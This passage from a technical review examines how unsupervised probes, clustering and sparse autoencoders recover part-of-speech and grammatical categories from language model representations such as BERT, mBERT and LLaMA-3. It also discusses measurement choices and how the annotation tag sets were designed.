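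The human categories have no vectors of their own, so their distortion is calculated from a model's vectors. K-means chooses its clusters to minimise distortion in those same vectors. This gives the model's clusters a large advantage but doesn't guarantee them a better score, because k-means ignores complexity and does not always find the best solution. The lower scores show that human categories are not the most compact grouping of a model's vectors. To show that people compress less efficiently than models, researchers would also need to score both groupings in a space based on human judgements of similarity.

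## Categories that appear when a probe is not given the labels

In *Asking without Telling*, Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020) developed latent subclass learning (LSL), a method between clustering and probing. The researcher supplies only a yes/no question, such as whether a phrase is a named entity (a specific name, date or amount). The probe divides the "yes" cases into subclasses without labels for them, and the researcher then compares these subclasses with the annotators' categories.

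### From a yes/no question to subclasses

For named entities, the method has four steps.

1. Collect phrases that annotators marked as named entities and, where possible, an equal number of ordinary noun phrases. Hide the entity types (person, place, date and so on) and keep only "yes" or "no".
2. Run the sentences through a frozen model and combine its vectors for each phrase into a single vector x.
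3. Train a classifier that gives x a score for each of 32 subclasses and combines the scores into one yes/no answer.
4. Assign each named entity to the subclass with its highest score.

The classifier's formula is

P(yes | x) = σ(log Σ exp(W_i x)), summed over the subclasses i = 1 to 32

Here W_i is a list of learned weights, W_i x is the score for subclass i, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). If S is the sum of e^(W_i x) over all subclasses, the formula simplifies to S/(1 + S), so one high score is enough for a "yes". With three subclasses and scores of 2, 0 and −1, S is 7.39 + 1 + 0.37 = 8.76, and the probability of "yes" is 8.76/9.76, or 90%. The first subclass contributes 84% of S, so the probe assigns the phrase to it. The training loss depends only on the yes/no answer, so putting a date in the same subclass as a person does not increase it.

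This formula does not require the probe to use more than one subclass, so Michael and colleagues added two terms based on entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread. Let C(x) be the probability distribution over subclasses for phrase x, H the entropy and N the number of subclasses.

- **Batch term:** log N − H(average of C(x)). It is large when most phrases fall into the same few subclasses, so minimising it prevents the probe from putting everything in one.
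- **Phrase term:** average of H(C(x)). It is large when single phrases are split between many subclasses, so minimising it prevents vague assignments.

The table shows the effect of each term on the results for named entities in BERT-large. The effective number of subclasses is the exponential of the entropy, so four subclasses count as 4 if they are equally large and as fewer if they are not.

| Terms used | Effective number of subclasses | Subclasses per phrase | Correct yes/no answers | Agreement with entity types (F1) |
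|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.85 | 1.45 | 96% | .41 |
| Batch term only | 4.78 | 31.23 | 96% | .27 |
| Phrase term only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 93% | .23 |
| Both | 7.00 | 1.10 | 88% | .48 |

The probe spread every phrase almost evenly over all 32 subclasses with only the batch term, and put every phrase in the same subclass with only the phrase term. Using both terms produced distinct subclasses but lowered the score on the yes/no question by eight points.

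The probe could perform its task well with fewer than three subclasses, so the entropy terms forced the further divisions. The representations still determined where those divisions fell. The labels also had some influence on the set-up, because the researchers weighted the two terms using the values that gave the best agreement with the annotation.

### B-cubed scores and normalised PMI

The F1 scores in the table come from B-cubed, which computes precision and recall for each phrase. A phrase's precision is the share of its subclass that has the same label as the phrase. Its recall is the share of all phrases with that label that are in its subclass. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P and R are the average precision and recall over all phrases.

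Suppose a probe sorts ten named entities like this:

| Subclass | Persons | Places | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Precision is 4/6 for each person, 2/6 for each place and 1 for each date, which averages 0.73. Recall is 1 for each person and place but 1/2 for each date, because the dates are split between two subclasses. The average recall is 0.80, and F1 is 0.77. Unlike the 90% rule, B-cubed has no threshold, and it lowers the score when a label is split.

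Normalised pointwise mutual information (nPMI) shows which labels end up together:

nPMI(a, b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] / −log P(a, b)

If we draw one phrase from the example at random and then another from the same subclass, allowing repeats, the probability of drawing a person and then a place is 0.6 × 4/6 × 2/6 = 0.133. If the subclasses were unrelated to the labels, it would be 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The nPMI is 0.25, so persons and places share a subclass more often than chance would predict. Persons and dates never share a subclass, which gives the minimum of −1. Dates paired with dates get the maximum of 1 even though they occupy two subclasses, because a label's nPMI with itself drops only when other labels share its subclasses.

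### The subclasses in ELMo and BERT

Michael and colleagues focused on BERT-large and ELMo, a model from 2018 that processes text one word at a time in both directions. The two models separated different types of entity.

| Entity type | ELMo (F1) | BERT-large (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Person | .81 | .48 |
| Date | .38 | .70 |
| Percentage | .28 | .60 |
| Organisation | .35 | .54 |
| Event | .02 | .03 |
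| Law | .01 | .02 |
| Language | .01 | .01 |

BERT grouped people with places and nationalities. One possible reason is that a person's name can indicate a country, which fits the clusters in which BERT sorts names by origin. Michael and colleagues suggest that BERT may also represent names less clearly as persons because it splits rare words, such as names, into pieces.

Both models also divided numbers differently from the annotators, who separated cardinals (*three*) from ordinals (*third*). The probes grouped ordinals with cardinals up to about seven and put larger numbers elsewhere. An ordinary probe could not have found this category, because no one had labelled it.

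The researchers attribute the near-zero scores for events, laws and languages to the world knowledge needed to recognise them. Their rarity may matter just as much. If all 20 names of laws fall into a subclass of 1,000 phrases, their precision is only .02, and the batch term makes the probe less likely to give them a small subclass of their own.

The next table gives the overall agreement for four kinds of annotation. The second column uses only BERT's context-free vectors. The last column is for a probe trained on BERT-large's representations with the full set of labels.

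| Annotation | Context-free vectors | ELMo | BERT-large | Fully supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | .26 | .50 | .50 | .87 |
| Grammatical dependencies | .11 | .29 | .19 | .84 |
| Phrase types | .34 | .30 | .35 | not given |
| Semantic roles | .26 | .24 | .24 | not given |

Putting everything in a single subclass would score .23 for named entities and .11 for dependencies. BERT's score of .19 for dependencies is therefore weak, even though a supervised probe recovers the same labels well. The pairs of dependency labels that tended to share a subclass formed recognisable groups, such as verb arguments, modifiers before a noun and modifiers after it. These groups follow word order as well as grammatical function.

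The phrase-type scores are weak evidence about either model. The LSL probes find subclasses by learning to distinguish real phrases from arbitrary stretches of text, and they did this correctly only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

#### Finer semantic roles

The semantic roles come from PropBank, a collection of sentences annotated for who did what to whom. It numbers each verb's main participants, typically using ARG0 for the one who acts and ARG1 for the one affected. The effective number of roles in the annotation is 8.7, but the probes found 22.4 subclasses in ELMo and 18.7 in BERT-large.

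Many of the extra subclasses divide the main roles. In BERT-large, ARG1 has a precision of .50 and a recall of .09, and an even split over 11 subclasses would give that recall. Michael and colleagues find this reasonable because a numbered role means different things with different verbs. For example, the thing someone eats and the thing someone believes are both ARG1.

Context-free vectors had a slightly higher F1 than either model (.26 against .24), but only because they produced fewer than three effective subclasses, which kept recall high. Their precision was .19, compared with .40 for ELMo and .37 for BERT-large.

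The number of subclasses is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the batch term rewards the probe for using many. In a test on coreference, where the annotation has only one positive label, the probes produced about 14 to 16 subclasses. The term doesn't determine the number by itself, since the same settings gave only 2 to 4 subclasses for relations such as a person's date of birth. Something in the representations supports the finer roles, but the count alone doesn't establish that each subclass is a meaningful role.

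### Why a missing category proves little

Michael and colleagues describe their test as having high specificity but low power. If a subclass corresponds to persons, that is strong evidence that the representations separate persons clearly, because the probe never saw that label. A supervised probe, by contrast, can reach high accuracy by combining many weak patterns in a large vector. But when no subclass corresponds to a category, LSL may have missed it, as in the dependency results, where the supervised probe found far more of the annotated distinctions in the same representations.

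The categories a probe finds also depend on the yes-or-no question it is trained to answer. A category of persons emerged from ELMo when the probe had to distinguish named entities from ordinary noun phrases, and different "no" examples could have produced different subclasses. Random variation in training is less of a concern, because the main patterns held across five runs.

For grammatical dependencies, there is more positive evidence from multilingual BERT (mBERT), which had the highest LSL score of the five models tested (.35). In *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) projected mBERT's representations into a smaller space that reflects distances between words in a syntax tree, and found clusters that largely agree with the relations in Universal Dependencies. They did not use the names of the relations to find the clusters, but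 their choice of space already favoured syntax.

### Parts of speech without tagged examples

LSL was not applied to parts of speech, but researchers have long tried to find them in untagged text, a task called part-of-speech induction. *Masked Part-Of-Speech Model* (Zhou, Zhang and Bansal, 2022) explains why this can work. A typical induction model assigns each word a hidden category, which must help predict both the word and the categories around it. Categories that follow a strict order, such as determiners before nouns, do this well, and they closely resemble parts of speech. BERT's vectors are not restricted in this way.

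Gupta, Shi and colleagues tested whether their method, SyntDEC, could reveal parts of speech by transforming mBERT's vectors (*Deep Clustering of Text Representations for Supervision-free Probing of Syntax*, 2020).

1. Average each word's vectors over all layers. Train a network to compress the result from 768 numbers to 75 and reconstruct the original from them.
2. Run k-means on the compressed vectors, with as many clusters as there are tags.
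3. Calculate the probability that each word belongs to each cluster. Sharpen these probabilities by squaring them, adjusting for cluster size and rescaling them to add up to 1.
4. Adjust the compression and the centroids so that the original probabilities move towards the sharpened ones, then repeat from step 3.

Throughout the last two steps, the network must still be able to reconstruct the original vectors. Without this requirement, all the words tended to collapse into one cluster.

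Gupta and colleagues measured many-to-one accuracy. They labeled each cluster with its most common tag and counted the words whose own tag matched that label. In the example with ten named entities, subclass A would be labeled "person" and the other two "date", so 8 out of 10 would be correct. The table shows averages over ten runs on about a million words of the Penn Treebank.

| Method, using mBERT | Many-to-one accuracy, 45 tags |
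|---|---|
| k-means on the original vectors | 72.4% |
| k-means after compression | 75.3% |
| SyntDEC | 77.6% |
| SyntDEC with added information about word endings | 79.5% |

A specialised induction model from 2018 did slightly better, at 80.8%. Zhou and colleagues calculate that the best possible system limited to one tag per word form would reach 94.6%.

#### How 72% fits with a match rate of 26%

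Even without the transformation, k-means labelled 72.4% of words correctly, whereas Sajjad and colleagues found that only 26% of mBERT's clusters matched a fine part-of-speech tag. Much of the difference comes from the measures. If 75% of the words in every cluster shared one tag, many-to-one accuracy would be 75%, but no cluster would meet the 90% rule. The samples also differ, because Gupta and colleagues counted every occurrence of common words such as *the*, which are easy to group, while Sajjad and colleagues kept at most ten occurrences of each word.

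Much of the accuracy also comes from the words themselves. SyntDEC reached 66.9% with only mBERT's context-free vectors and 79.2% with mBERT's best single layer, the fifth, so context added about 12 points.

#### What the transformation adds

On the 45 tags, the transformation raised accuracy by about five points, more than the variation between runs would explain. It helped more on one-to-one accuracy, a stricter measure that allows each tag only one cluster. For English with 12 coarse tags, one-to-one accuracy rose from 54.4% to 65.9%.

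In the four-word example with *Sweden* and *Swedish*, a transformation could produce this kind of gain by shrinking the distance between countries relative to that between word classes. But nothing in SyntDEC's training refers to grammar. It sharpens groups that are already fairly distinct, so parts of speech must be prominent at this coarse level of clustering. Nouns, numerals and pronouns improved the most, while verb forms remained badly confused.

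As with LSL, the training used no labels, but the researchers used information about the tags in the design. They set the number of clusters to the number of tags and used the tagged English text to choose the other settings.

Tests on other languages suggest that the clusters reflect more than vocabulary. Gupta and colleagues learned clusters from English and applied them to nine other languages. The average accuracy on 12 tags was 73.6%, compared with 75.6% for clusters learned from each language itself. Japanese reached 80.3% with the English clusters, though it shares almost no words with English.

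Combining mBERT with a dedicated induction model gives less consistent gains. When Zhou and colleagues added mBERT's representations to their induction model, average accuracy over ten languages rose from 70.2% to 72.5%, but accuracy fell slightly for English and Japanese. These figures are from the best of several runs, chosen by comparison with the correct tags.

Gupta and colleagues also compared SyntDEC with a supervised probe at each layer. The supervised probe did well even in the upper layers, where SyntDEC's accuracy dropped. In English BERT, for instance, it fell from 73.9% at layer 6 to 61.5% at layer 11. A supervised probe can therefore still recover parts of speech in layers where they are no longer the main division among the vectors. They may remain there as smaller groups, since Sajjad and colleagues found the most matches around layers 8 to 10 when they used 1,000 clusters.

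### Unsupervised results from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies of decoder models also show that the groups a representation forms don't reflect all the information it contains. *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* (2025) reports that commas and adjectives produce similar patterns of activity in LLaMA-3's early layers but distinct patterns in later ones. An unsupervised method may therefore miss a distinction in one layer and find it in another.

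In the six decoders that *Everyone Was Right* covers, the general difference between nouns and verbs accounts for only 1–3% of the variation among individual occurrences of words. Another 2–8% is specific to a particular word used in one class, such as *walk* as a verb.

This word-specific part also carries information about word class. The researchers removed the general noun–verb direction, then trained probes to tell each word's noun uses from its verb uses. The probes were still right 90% and 94% of the time in the two largest models, compared with 50% for guessing. A transformation that only stretches the general direction would therefore miss the information about word class that is specific to individual words.

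A category can matter to the model even if it accounts for only a small share of the variation. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) tracked the next-word predictions of GPT-2 small, an early decoder, during training. Behaviour shared by a whole class of words appeared before behaviour specific to individual words. So word classes can guide a model's predictions early in training, even if differences between words later account for much more of the distance between vectors.

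Some researchers now test the same representations both with and without labels. For example, *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) pairs clustering with linear probes for emotion labels.

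## Parts of speech in sparse autoencoder features

Clustering puts each occurrence of a word in a single group, so *Swedish* has to be grouped with either *Sweden* or the other adjectives. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes the same occurrence with several units, so it could use one unit for the country and another for the word class. If a language model represents grammar separately from meaning, an SAE might reveal this where clustering can't.

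### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that learns to copy a language model's representations. It works in three steps.

1. Multiply the representation h, which has 4,096 numbers in LLaMA-3-8B, by a matrix of learned weights to get a much longer list, such as 131,072 numbers.
2. Keep the k largest numbers and set the rest to zero.
3. Rebuild the original representation from the numbers that remain.

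In symbols, with W and b standing for learned weights:

z = TopK(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the original and the copy. Each position in z is a feature, which some papers call a latent, and a feature is active on a word if its number there isn't zero. Every feature has its own direction v_i, a column of W_d, so the copy is a weighted sum of a few directions:

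ĥ = b_d + Σ z_i v_i, summed over the active features

Some SAEs use a penalty on the numbers in z instead of a fixed k.

Researchers hope that each sparse autoencoder feature stands for one concept. A single position in the model's own vectors often stands for several. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) cites a position in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

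Accurate reconstruction does not show that an SAE's features correspond to anything the model has learned. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) trained SAEs on Pythia-70m, a small open model, and on a version of it with random weights. The SAEs reproduced about the same share of the variance in both models' activations, though the untrained model had learned nothing about language.

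The loss alone can't determine which concepts an SAE finds. Suppose again that each word's vector is the sum of a country part and a word-class part, and that the sample contains the noun and the adjective for 200 countries. An SAE with 202 features could use one for each country and one for each word class, with two active per word. An SAE with 400 features could use one for each word, with only one active at a time. Both SAEs would reconstruct the vectors perfectly, but only the first would have a feature for adjectives. Whether an SAE has a feature for a grammatical category can therefore depend on its size and on how many features are active at a time.

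### Features for 17 parts of speech

In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAE features correspond to parts of speech. They used the GUM treebank, which contains about 250,000 English words from genres such as news, blogs and legal texts. Each word has one of the 17 Universal Dependencies tags. They ran the text through LLaMA-3-8B, then passed the representations from layer 30, close to the model's output, through a public SAE with 131,072 features.

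When LLaMA split a word into pieces, the researchers used only the features of the first piece. This may lose information, because a decoder-only model computes the first piece's vector without using the pieces that follow. Pythia, for example, splits *upholds* into *up* and *holds*, and *up* gives little sign that the word is a verb.

For each tag, they trained a separate probe on the features to distinguish words with that tag from all others:

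P(tag | z) = σ(β₀ + Σ β_i z_i)

Training the probe minimises Σ|β_i| + C × (prediction error), with C set to 0.1. The first term is an L1 penalty, which pushes most of the weights β_i to exactly zero. Even so, the probe for nouns kept 10,043 features, and the probe for coordinating conjunctions kept 645.

The researchers then ranked the features with positive weights from largest to smallest and measured how many they needed from the top of the list. If T is the set of words with a given tag, the coverage of the top k features is

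coverage(k) = (words in T on which at least one of the top k features is active) / (all words in T)

They took the smallest k that gave a coverage of at least 95%. Suppose a text contains ten prepositions: *of* five times, *in* three times and *by* twice. If the top three features respond to *of*, *in* and *by* respectively, coverage rises from 50% to 80% to 100%, and k is 3. A single feature for prepositions would give a k of 1, but so would a feature active on every word in the text.

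The paper gives most of the values of k as percentages of the features with non-zero weights. Converted back to counts, they are:

| Type of tag | Features needed for 95% coverage |
|---|---|
| Open classes | noun 34, interjection 38, verb 52, proper noun 60, adverb 72, adjective 81 |
| Closed classes | coordinating conjunction 4, particle 8, determiner 11, numeral 12, adposition 16, subordinating conjunction 17, pronoun 20, auxiliary 28 |
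| Other | punctuation 7, symbol 26, unclassified (X) 82 |

No single feature covers a whole tag. One feature has by far the largest weight for determiners and another for punctuation, but adjectives, adverbs and proper nouns have no dominant feature. Together the 17 groups contain 498 different features, 12% of which belong to more than one group.

Closed classes need about 15 features on average and open classes about 56. Bondielli and colleagues warn that this difference may be a poor measure of how abstract the categories are. A closed class has few words, so a handful of features that each respond to one word can cover it. Features may cover a tag less well when it has many different words but few examples. The unclassified tag X has only 331 words in the training data but needs 82 features, and those features were active on just 73% of X words in new text, compared with 95% or more for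 most other tags.

The values of k also depend on the ranking. A feature with a large weight that is rarely active adds one to k but little to the coverage, so a smaller set of features might cover the same words. An L1 penalty tends to keep only one of two features that usually occur together, so the ranked list doesn't include every feature related to a tag.

#### Other layers

Bondielli and colleagues repeated the analysis at layers 2 and 15. The total number of features hardly changed (530, 501 and 498), and they conclude that the organisation is stable across layers. The counts for individual tags varied more.

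| Tag | Layer 2 | Layer 15 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 12 | 38 | 34 |
| Proper noun | 22 | 47 | 60 |
| Adposition | 71 | 35 | 16 |
| Subordinating conjunction | 7 | 51 | 17 |

At layer 2, prepositions and other adpositions need about six times as many features as nouns, but at layer 30 nouns need more. At layer 15, subordinating conjunctions also need more features than nouns. The number of different words in each class doesn't change from layer to layer, so vocabulary size can't fully explain these differences. The contrast between open and closed classes may not hold for the model as a whole.

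### How much the groups overlap

A group of features can cover a tag and still be active on many other words. To measure this, the researchers recorded how often each of the 17 groups was active on words of each tag in new text. A group counts as active if at least one of its features is. They then calculated a distinctiveness score:

D(c) = (share of words with tag c on which c's group is active) / (sum of the same share over all 17 groups)

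The average was 0.27. If every group were equally active on every word, it would be 1/17, or 0.06.

The denominator of the score for tag c adds up the groups that are active on words with tag c, so a score of 1 means that only the group for c is active on those words. Bondielli and colleagues interpret a score of 1 as meaning that the group is active only on words with its own tag. But if the noun features were active on every verb, the score for verbs would fall and the score for nouns would not change.

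The denominator of D is the average number of groups that respond to a word, and it equals the group's own share divided by D. For nouns, the share is 0.949 and D is 0.336, so a noun in the test text activates an average of 0.949/0.336 = 2.8 groups, its own and nearly two others. An interjection activates about ten groups on average.

Many of the overlaps make linguistic sense. Features for verbs and nouns are both active on words like *drink*, which can be either, and features for subordinating conjunctions overlap with those for prepositions because *after* and *since* belong to both classes. Features for adjectives also overlap with those for nouns, possibly because the vectors near the output of a decoder help predict the next word, and a noun often follows an adjective.

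The overlap was greater in a set of short test sentences, such as "There is a dog" and "I walk". The researchers built the sentences from 160 nouns and 20 verbs, and treated every active group as a predicted tag. Recall was 0.94, so the correct group was nearly always active. Precision was only 0.19 because, on average, about five groups were active on each word and only one could be correct.

Part of the problem is that some features respond to the first word of a sentence, whatever its class. When the researchers put "1." before "I saw the cute cat", the extra features appeared on the number instead of *I*. Precision also rose slightly whenever they added a word or a full stop to a sentence, as one would expect if the first word causes many of the errors. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes a class of features that depend on a word's position relative to the start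 of a sentence or paragraph. First-word features could also explain some of the result for interjections, which often begin a sentence.

### How much comes from the words themselves

These probes might succeed just by recognising words, so Bondielli and colleagues made several comparisons. Macro F1 in the table is the F1 score averaged over the tags, so rare tags count as much as common ones.

| Input to the probe | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
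|---|---|---|
| SAE features, layer 30 | .88 | .78 |
| SAE features, with a random tag for each word | .54 | .42 |
| Original vectors, layer 30 | .92 | .84 |
| Context-free vectors | .88 | .78 |
| The 498 selected features | .87 | .76 |
| Random features instead of the selected ones | .24 | .16 |

The second row is a control task. Each word form received an arbitrary tag, so a probe could only learn the tags by memorising words. The researchers conclude from the gap between .54 and .88 that word identity plays a minor role. (The text of the paper gives a macro F1 of .97 for the real tags, while the table of results gives .78. The text also describes the gap as 34–37 points, which fits .78 but not .97, so .97 is probably a mistake.)

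The conclusion doesn't follow from the gap. The control shows that the probe does more than memorise arbitrary pairs of words and tags. But words with similar vectors often share a real tag, and a probe can use that similarity without any information from the sentence.

However, probes on context-free vectors score exactly the same as probes on the SAE features from layer 30, so the SAE probe performs no better overall than one that sees only the word. The context-free result agrees with the 89% that Tenney and colleagues obtained from BERT's context-free layer in 2019. Context adds four points to the score for the original vectors at layer 30, but the SAE's score lacks this gain.

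Even with equal averages, the SAE probe might be better on words with more than one possible tag and worse on others. Researchers could test this by scoring only the occurrences where a word doesn't have its usual tag, such as *plan* used as a verb.

The last two rows show that the selected features carry most of the tag information that the probe finds in the full SAE. Random features are a weak comparison because the researchers chose the 498 features partly for being active on many words, while a random feature may be active on very few. Random features that are active about as often would make a fairer comparison.

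Bondielli and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied only one model with one SAE, and that a feature's large weight in a probe doesn't show that the model uses that feature. They did not test whether changing features would change LLaMA's predictions.

### Feature splitting and feature absorption

An SAE might need 34 features for nouns even if the model represented nouns as a single category, because SAEs can break up a category in two ways.

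In feature splitting, several narrow features replace one broad feature as the SAE grows. Solinsky and Pakhomov found what looks like an example in Pythia-70m's context-free vectors. Three of its features for plural nouns favour different meanings:

- people and organisations, such as *farmers*, *voters* and *companies*
- objects, such as *lamps*, *trucks* and *buckets*
- art, learning and religion, such as *songs*, *poems* and *monks*

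Like BERT's mixed clusters, each of these features combines a grammatical property with a topic. The first and third also overlap, since *teachers* and *artists* are among the strongest words for both.

In feature absorption, a broad feature still exists but is inactive on some of the words it should cover. Suppose the vector for *children* is p + c, where p is a direction shared by all plural nouns and c is specific to this word. An SAE can reconstruct the vector with two active features, one for p and one for c. It can also use a single feature with the direction p + c, which lets it use another active feature elsewhere. In that case the plural feature is active on *dogs* and *tables* but not on *children*, though the model represents all three as plural.

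Absorption makes features misleading evidence of a model's categories. A researcher who examined only the plural feature might conclude that the model doesn't treat *children* as a plural. In the coverage test, the absorbed words would need their own features, which would increase k. The 34 noun features could therefore be one general feature with 33 sets of exceptions or 34 separate groups of nouns, and the coverage score doesn't show which.

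### How size changes the categories

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) propose that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features, and that larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common. On this theory, a broad feature that splits in a medium-sized SAE should return in a larger one, alongside its narrower versions. They dispute the usual view that larger SAEs find ever narrower categories.

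One study trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which convert a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the feature directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger SAE. To test whether features split into narrower ones as SAEs grow, the study looked for a single feature that identifies a prefix beginning with *a*. The best match became worse as the SAE grew, then improved again at the largest sizes.

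This dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active features as the largest ones. Peng and colleagues therefore suspect that splitting comes mainly from allowing too few active features. The example of the 200 countries shows how this could work, since an SAE limited to one active feature per word cannot represent country and word class separately.

Unlike SAE features, k-means clusters simply became smaller as their number increased. K-means has to replace a coarse grouping with finer ones, whereas an SAE can keep both.

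Parts of speech are among the most common properties a word can have, so on this theory a large SAE should recover them if they are basic features of the model. The SAE that Bondielli and colleagues used was as large as the largest in this study, yet it had no single feature for any tag. Perhaps the model has no such basic features, or perhaps the SAE allowed too few features to be active at once. The evidence from embedding models is also indirect, because recording each word's part of speech is of little use in a vector for a whole text.

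#### Hierarchical autoencoders

Another way to keep both levels is to build them into the SAE. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, attach a small SAE to every feature of a larger one:

ĥ = Σ (z_j d_j + U_j SAE_j(D_j h)), summed over the active top-level features j

The first term is the broad feature with its direction d_j. In the second term, D_j reduces the representation to a smaller space, where the small SAE selects one narrower feature, and U_j converts the result back. The narrower features can be active only when the broad one is. In Gemma 2-2B, for example, a broad feature for marriage has narrower ones for divorce and engagement.

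Muchane and colleagues report that their design produces more accurate copies than a standard SAE, with features at least as easy to interpret. Their examples concern meaning, but the same design could hold a feature for verbs, with narrower features under it for past-tense verbs and gerunds. This would reduce the incentive for absorption, because a narrow feature would no longer compete with its parent for a place among the k active features.

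In a hierarchy, each narrower feature has only one parent, even when more than one would fit. For example, a feature for plural nouns that name people could belong under "plural" or under "person". A word can still have both properties, because several top-level features can be active at once.

### Single features for number, gender and tense

Some features track narrow grammatical properties, though no single feature covers a whole part of speech. Solinsky and Pakhomov found one dominant feature for plural nouns in Llama-3.1-8B and another in Gemma-2-2b. They tested each feature by changing it and observing which verb forms the model preferred.

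Their test used pairs of sentences that differ only in the number of the subject, such as "The man in the park" and "The men in the park". They gave one feature in the plural sentence the value it has in the singular one, and calculated

strength = (new score − plural score) / (singular score − plural score)

The score measures how strongly the model prefers singular verbs like *is* to plural ones like *are*. If the score is 2 for the singular sentence and −2 for the plural one, and the change raises the plural sentence's score to 0, the strength is 2/4 = 0.5, so the feature accounts for half the difference. They also made the reverse change, from singular to plural. The table shows the ranges over three types of sentence.

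| Model | Plural to singular | Singular to plural |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, dominant feature | 0.33–0.88 | 0.67–0.96 |
| Gemma-2-2b, dominant feature | 0.47–1.10 | 0.25–0.37 |

These effects are large for a single feature, since Llama's SAE has 32,768 features and Gemma's has 16,384. Both features come from the context-free vectors, so they identify plural word forms rather than plurals that depend on context, such as "deer" in "two deer".

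Pythia-70m has no dominant plural feature. For one type of sentence, eight features each had a strength of at least 0.2, and their strengths added up to 3.6. Separate contributions could not total much more than 1, so the features must overlap in their effects. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their SAEs sometimes split what should be a single feature, because two other plural features in Pythia's first layer behaved almost identically.

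Changing a feature can also give a false impression of its normal role. One feature in Pythia strongly promoted plural verbs when researchers activated it after phrases like "the man that the dog sees". Without intervention, however, its value there depended on the nearer noun, *dog*, rather than on *man*, the subject of the coming verb. Researchers therefore need to check when a feature is normally active as well as how changing it affects the output.

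Brinkmann and colleagues found SAE features that represent grammatical properties across languages. They trained probes for number, gender, tense and other properties on Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, using text in 23 languages. They then identified the 32 SAE features with the most influence on each probe. Up to half of these were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark gender.

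Removing all features shared by at least two languages reduced the average accuracy of the Llama probes to 61%, which is near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it almost as much, to 64%.

They also changed single features while the models translated sentences, and could often turn a present tense into a past one or a feminine pronoun into a masculine one, usually without changing other grammatical properties. However, they had to choose the feature values separately for each property and language, often well above those that occur naturally, and the models sometimes produced nonsense. Some features that strongly affected a probe had little effect on the translations.

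Even these features don't always correspond to a single grammatical value. The sets for singular and masculine shared 40.6% of their features, compared with an average of 13.9% for all pairs. Brinkmann and colleagues attribute this to words that express both, such as the French pronoun *il*.

The Penn tag set has separate tags for singular and plural nouns. But Solinsky and Pakhomov found many features that are stronger on plural nouns and only one that is stronger on singular nouns in the context-free vectors of all three models. They conclude that the models mark plurals and that singular is the default. If so, a search for a "singular noun" feature could fail even in a model that always produces the correct verb form.

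## Whether the tag sets are the right standard

When a model has no cluster or feature for a tag, the cause may lie in the tag as well as in the model. People designed the tag sets for jobs other than describing a language model's vectors.

### How the designers chose the tags

The Penn tags descend from those of the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English with 87 basic tags. Most later projects added more, up to 197, because they wanted a separate code for every class of words with its own grammatical behaviour. In *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English*, Marcus, Marcinkiewicz and Santorini (1993) explain why they reduced the number of tags for the Penn Treebank. They expected people to use the corpus for statistical methods, which work poorly on tags with few examples. They therefore dropped many distinctions that a user could recover from the word itself or from the sentence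 structure, which they annotated separately.

| Words | Brown Corpus | Penn Treebank | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositions and subordinating conjunctions | Separate tags | One tag, IN | The sentence structure shows which is which, because conjunctions come before clauses |
| Forms of *be*, *have* and *do* | Tags of their own | Same tags as other verbs | The word itself shows the difference |
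| *think* in "to think" and "we think" | One tag, VB | VB and VBP | The tag should reflect the word's role in the sentence |
| *one* in "the one" | CD, cardinal number | NN, singular noun | Same as above |

The designers removed most tags that cover a single word, but the tag TO covers only *to*, both as a preposition and before an infinitive. By contrast, the prepositions *from* and *into* are both tagged IN.

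These decisions affect the match rates. Suppose a cluster contains occurrences of *think*, *know* and *guess*, half of them after *to* and half after *we*. Under the Penn tags, VB covers only 50% of the cluster, so it has no match. Under the Brown tags, the same cluster would be 100% VB. A cluster that mixes *because* with *under* matches the Penn tag IN, but it would match nothing in Universal Dependencies, which puts the two words in different classes.

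Bjerva, Plank and Bos introduced semantic tags in 2016, in *Semantic Tagging with Deep Residual Networks*, to mark distinctions in meaning that part-of-speech tags miss. *Every*, *some* and *no* are all determiners in the Penn scheme, but a program that draws conclusions from a sentence has to tell them apart. Such a program rarely needs the tag alone to show whether a decimal is a percentage or a sum of money, so the semantic tag set doesn't need to divide decimals as BERT does.

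### Where annotators disagree

Even with a fixed list of tags, trained people don't always choose the same one. Marcus and colleagues gave eight 2,000-word samples to four annotators with graduate training in linguistics. When they tagged text by hand, pairs of annotators disagreed on an average of 7.2% of the words. When they corrected the output of an automatic tagger, they disagreed on 4.1%. One text caused a disproportionate share of the disagreement in the correction task, because it was full of a symbol that stood for chemical formulas and the guidelines had no rule for it.

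Some of these cases have no right answer. The Penn Treebank let annotators give a word two tags if they couldn't decide between them, and the same few pairs kept coming up, such as adjective or past participle, and noun or gerund. Marcus and colleagues illustrate the problem with a joke by Katharine Hepburn, "Grant can be outspoken—but not by anyone I know". *Outspoken* looks like an adjective until *by* shows that it is the past participle of an invented verb, *outspeak*.

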